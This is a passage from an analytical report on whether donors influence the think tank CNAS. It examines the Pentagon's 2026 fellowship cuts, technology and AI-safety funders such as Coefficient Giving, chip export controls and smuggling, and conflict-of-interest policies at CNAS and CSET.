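A charge about Taiwan is weaker. According to Wikipedia's article, Taiwan gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in the years before a 2020 report that recommended stronger US diplomatic and security ties with Taiwan. Taiwan had an obvious interest in that recommendation, but closer ties are a broad aim with support in both parties, and the article describes no payment for the report itself.

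### The defense technology task force

In September 2024 CNAS published *Integration for Innovation*, a task force report on how the Pentagon could adopt new technology faster, including AI. The task force had members from government, industry, universities and investment firms. Kelley Vlahos objected that it included executives from five CNAS donors. According to Vlahos, from 2019 to 2023 Lockheed Martin gave at least $600,000, RTX at least $450,000, Leidos at least $300,000, Booz Allen at least $250,000 and Palantir at least $175,000, for a total of at least $1.775 million. She asked how a think tank could claim independence while asking its donors' executives to help produce its analysis.

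Vlahos disclosed in the article that she is a senior adviser at the Quincy Institute, which wants a more restrained US foreign policy. The institute would probably oppose much of CNAS's defense work no matter who funded it, but Vlahos's objection does not depend on her politics.

She went too far in writing that these companies "benefit from every single proposal" in the report. CNAS's *Integration for Innovation* (2024) makes four "deliberately broad" recommendations. It recommends that senior officials take personal responsibility for particular projects and that the military services create better careers for people who work on innovation. It also recommends that the Pentagon develop equipment in short cycles, with regular testing and changes, and that Congress make it easier to move money between programs within a year. It's hard to see how Lockheed Martin gains much from a new career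 path for officers. Faster buying and more flexible budgets could help all five companies, but could also help newer rivals take business from Lockheed and RTX.

Palantir had a clearer interest. The report calls Palantir and SpaceX the most successful large-scale disruptors in defense, and criticizes the Pentagon for contracting practices that each company had to sue to change. It also includes a case study of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program for which Palantir supplies software. Still, the report does not recommend that the Pentagon buy anything from Palantir, so the conflict is less direct than with the B-21.

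Some of the authors had interests of their own, which Vlahos did not discuss. Michael Brown, who chaired the task force with Robert Work and Ellen Lord, is a partner at Shield Capital, a venture firm that invests in defense technology. Easier entry into the defense market may benefit an investor in new companies more than an established contractor. CNAS gives Brown's job in the author biography on the report's web page, so readers can at least take it into account.

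The report discloses donors' money less clearly. The acknowledgments thank task force members for their time and expertise and credit unspecified "support to the Defense program", but do not mention that some members' employers were donors. CNAS did defend itself in advance by including its standard independence statement, a reminder of its yearly donor list, and a note that the contents do not reflect every participant's views.

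Similar ideas had official support, but much of the agreement came from the same few people. In March 2024, a commission on Pentagon budgeting that Congress had created recommended more flexibility. One of the CNAS task force's chairs had been the commission's vice chair. A 2023 Atlantic Council commission on faster adoption of defense technology included Work and Lord, along with executives from Palantir and Booz Allen.

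### The Pentagon's 2026 decision

In February 2026 the Pentagon cut a tie with CNAS when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo ending certain fellowships that let senior officers spend a year at a university or think tank instead of a military war college. *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists 93 fellowships at 22 institutions that were canceled starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Harvard lost 21, while CNAS, the Brookings Institution, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations lost two each. Officers already in the programs could finish.

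In a video, Hegseth announced a complete end to military attendance at several universities. But Blackman (2026) pointed out in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ’03 Axes Military Fellowship at ‘Elite Colleges’* that the memo covered only the senior fellowships.

Hegseth wrote that the department would no longer invest in institutions that failed to improve officers' ability to fight wars or that undermined American values. Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, said that the canceled programs no longer met standards for "rigor, realism, and mission relevance". Neither cited donors as a reason or gave any evidence about CNAS in particular.

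The memo also lists possible replacements, and one criterion is "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". This gives think tanks that want Pentagon fellows a reason to avoid criticizing the Pentagon, and this incentive comes from a government body rather than a company.

The cuts may also reduce contact between officers and civilian researchers. In the NOTUS article *Hegseth's Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members*, Carrie Lee, who used to teach at a military college, said the department was cutting itself off from research just as it was turning to AI.

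The memo does not mention research grants or contracts, so it did not by itself end any Pentagon funding for CNAS's research. It also did not limit gifts to CNAS from Pentagon contractors, which totaled at least $1.4 million in fiscal 2024.

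## Checking the charges over technology companies and AI safety funders

The money behind CNAS's AI work has drawn two criticisms. One is that technology companies gain from advice to spend more on AI and outcompete China. The other is that philanthropists worried about AI disasters buy support for chip export controls and rules on the most capable models, which suit AI companies close to the funder. The two criticisms conflict on export controls, which cost Nvidia, a CNAS donor, sales in China, while CNAS's largest AI funder pays for research that supports them.

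### What technology companies stand to gain

CNAS's technology program advocates more energy and computing infrastructure for AI in the United States and wider use of American AI abroad. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build that infrastructure and sell that AI. CNAS's fundraising page also tells companies that its corporate partners "shape strategic policy" conversations. Vlahos made one version of this charge against CNAS by name, in a complaint about the defense technology task force, whose members included a Palantir executive.

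The charge is hard to test against such broad advice, because almost any plan to keep the United States ahead of China in AI will help some large American technology company. Politicians in both parties also want such a plan.

Narrower proposals are more revealing. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a roundup of its experts' work on chips, includes the commentary "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China", which argues that selling chips outright reduces America's lead for little benefit. Customers usually rent AI chips through cloud services, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest ones. All three gave CNAS more than Nvidia did in fiscal 2024. There is no sign that a cloud company prompted the commentary, but readers would want to know about those gifts when they weigh the proposal.

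### Coefficient Giving's ties to AI companies

Coefficient Giving sells no product, so the charge against it depends on its links to companies that do. Politico described many of these links in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In 2017 the grantmaker, then named Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic. When the article came out, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

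The OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, so Open Philanthropy got no shares in return. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic but promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That removes most of his personal profit motive, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

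Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funder or its grantees. He is probably right about the motive, since someone who invested mainly to get rich would be unlikely to promise the profits to charity. But a funder who believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals could still favor rules that help Anthropic.

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given CNAS several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre's work, and that Scharre had since called for the government to license advanced AI. CNAS spokesperson Alexa Whaley replied that the think tank takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission. That reply does not address Scharre's case. But the article shows only that the grant came before the advocacy, and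 Scharre may have received the grant because Open Philanthropy already liked his views.

It is also unclear whether licensing would help the companies linked to the funder. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench those companies. Levine replied that the rules would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare start-ups with less dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a start-up with a small model might escape the rules at first, then face them when it tried to catch up with the leaders, who would already have lawyers and testing teams.

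OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Scharre therefore disagreed with Clark, whose company Moskovitz had invested in.

### The fellows in Congress

Most of the Politico article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. By late 2023, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity.

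Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

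An August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy complicates those replies. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said it did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Spokespeople for two of the senators with fellows said the senators made their own policy decisions.

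CNAS has since worked with Horizon directly. In November 2025 it announced the AI Policy Leadership Network, a part-time program for experienced people from government, the military, think tanks and industry. CNAS and Horizon run it with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The announcement does not name the program's funders, and nothing in it indicates that the program places staff in congressional offices. Politico made its charge about the fellows against Open Philanthropy and Horizon, and extending it to CNAS is an inference.

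Critics have made a similar charge about chip policy. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders, and named Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner later wrote about Ben Buchanan, who went to the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money at the time. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

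Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its article does not mention CNAS. Here too, the charge is against the funder's wider network, and applying it to CNAS is an inference.

### Who gains from CNAS's AI recommendations

The table shows how four of CNAS's main positions on AI would probably affect its donors' businesses. It leaves out Coefficient Giving, which has no commercial stake of its own.

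| Recommendation | Donors likely to gain | Donors likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls and action against smuggling | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete for scarce chips | Nvidia, Qualcomm, members of the Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Security features built into AI chips | None clearly | Nvidia and other chip designers |
| Testing or licensing of the most capable AI models | Large developers, if the rules hold back smaller rivals | The same developers, which would bear the costs |
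| Faster military adoption of AI | Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI and cloud companies | Older contractors, if newer rivals take their business |

The AI safety funder and the technology donors seem to differ most on military AI. Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon benefit when it buys faster. A funder worried about accidents has no obvious reason to want that, and the CNAS project that Coefficient Giving supports looks for ways military AI could fail. *Integration for Innovation*, the task force report on faster adoption, fits the charge against technology donors much better than the charge against AI safety funders.

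The second row refers mainly to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which CNAS lists as further reading for that project. It proposes security mechanisms on AI chips that could help governments control who uses the chips and how. Chip designers would have to build these features, and foreign buyers might not trust the result. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia told China, in a reply that did not address CNAS, that its chips had no "backdoors". The episode shows why a chip designer might resist the CNAS proposal.

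### Chips, smuggling and Nvidia

CNAS's advice on chips is the best test of whether corporate donors control its work. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. One order in the paper was priced at $120 million for servers with 2,400 Nvidia chips. At that price, 140,000 chips would be worth about $7 billion.

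The estimate is very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases with a statistical model, which gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. They also used press reports and 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. They write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is too confident given that their range starts at 10,000.

The paper makes six recommendations, several of which would put new demands on Nvidia:

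- Chip companies and their distributors would check buyers more carefully and report what they had done to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls.
- The bureau would require notice when a controlled chip is exported or changes owners.
- Chip designers would add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.
- Intelligence agencies would help the bureau find smugglers.
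- Congress would reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf.
- Congress would raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

The acknowledgments credit Open Philanthropy and link to CNAS's general donor list, but do not mention that Nvidia is a donor. In this case, the unmentioned donor is a company that the advice would hurt. Both authors also work elsewhere, Grunewald at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Fist at the Institute for Progress, so a full check of who paid for their time would have to include those groups' funders.

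Nvidia has a lot to lose from limits on chip exports to China, where it could make as much as $50 billion in a year from AI chip sales, according to the New York Times article *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that also gives to CNAS, lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer chips to American customers before selling them to China. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that other buyers would take every chip that did not go to China. If so, export controls cost Nvidia less than the $50 billion figure suggests, but its lobbying shows it still wants those sales. Qualcomm, which was on CNAS's fiscal 2020 donor list, also has large sales in China to protect.

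CNAS has continued to publish work that goes against these donors' interests. In August 2025, CNAS (2025) ran a commentary blaming lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the US government's decision to allow H20 sales to China again. The next month, a CNAS commentary in Just Security (2025) argued that Chinese AI labs could probably switch away from Nvidia's technology, which undercuts the claim that chip sales keep China dependent on the US. When the US government allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) warned that the chips were much better than anything China could get at home.

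The dispute grew in November 2026, when a scandal at Nvidia put the Trump administration under scrutiny for how top American AI chips had reached China (Bond and Lucas, 2026, *Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue*). Huang resigned and then returned as chief executive that month. Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's economics program, said on Bloomberg television that the allegations of chip diversion and Chinese influence were serious and needed a thorough investigation, according to CNAS. She and Vivek Chilukuri also argued in a commentary, "The Real Nvidia Scandal", that the stakes went beyond the company.

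Nvidia does not seem to have answered CNAS's chip research directly, and its sharpest replies went to others. When Anthropic called for tighter controls and action against smugglers in 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales" about chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters, Fortune reported. Nvidia also dismissed Congress's proposed limits as the work of "A.I. doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. This resembles the charge against AI safety funders, but Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.

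Evidence has since lent more support to CNAS's view of smuggling. In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then challenged Huang's remark, according to a news report posted by Banks's office (2026). Nvidia said that strict compliance was "a top priority" and that it did not service diverted systems, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). PBS News reported that Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

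### What advice against a donor proves

CNAS's chip research is strong evidence that Nvidia does not control what CNAS publishes about export controls, but much weaker evidence that no donor influences the work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant provides about 11 times as much per year as the most Nvidia could have given in fiscal 2024, and a think tank that depended on Coefficient Giving could risk losing Nvidia's money. Having rival donors doesn't guarantee independence either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, includes both Nvidia and Anthropic in its *Our Supporters* list, but the list doesn't show which of them has more influence there, if either does.

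Coefficient Giving may also have picked CNAS because researchers there already wanted to govern AI through chips. In that case its money didn't change their views, but it still paid for more reports, briefings and staff on their side of the debate.

Support from outside the funder's network makes it less likely that CNAS took its position because of the money. Banks described his version of the GAIN AI Act as an "America First" policy, and Warren, a liberal Democrat, has joined him in questioning Nvidia. The federal smuggling case also supports one of CNAS's main factual claims. CSET's agreement is weaker evidence because CSET has the same main funder.

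### Eric Schmidt and FTX

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief on CNAS's donor list, invested early in Anthropic through his family office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*. The article does not mention CNAS.

Anthropic was not on CNAS's fiscal 2024 donor list, but a policy that helped the company could still benefit several CNAS donors. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic. Amazon, another donor, planned in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in it, and Google was in talks to invest as well, according to Politico. Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, so their interests do not always match Anthropic's.

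The FTX gift matters much less. It was $25,000, about 0.1 percent of CNAS's revenue in fiscal 2022. CNAS returned the money, and nothing connects the gift to a particular AI report. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a famous backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and has made AI risk one of its main causes. He had also put $500 million into Anthropic. According to InfluenceWatch, the gift became public in January 2023, when the bankrupt company released a list of its creditors.

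### How Georgetown handles staff interests

CSET depends on Coefficient Giving even more than CNAS does, but it publishes a clear procedure for its staff's own conflicts of interest. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, employees must tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships or financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET records these in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and when a new project begins. If there is a conflict, CSET can add a disclosure to the report or take the person off the project.

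A similar rule for everyone who helps write a CNAS report would have covered Michael Brown, the venture investor who chaired the defense technology task force. A formal review could have considered whether he should lead a project that might benefit his firm's investments.

The public cannot see the register, so outsiders have to trust CSET to act on what it contains. The register also covers employees' interests but not donors'. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in CSET's top band, "$10,000,000+", and taking one researcher off a project would not reduce CSET's dependence on that money. CSET also lists Nvidia ($2,500 to $14,999), Microsoft and Scale AI as donors. It accepts some anonymous gifts from donors it does not describe, whereas CNAS allows anonymous gifts only from individuals.
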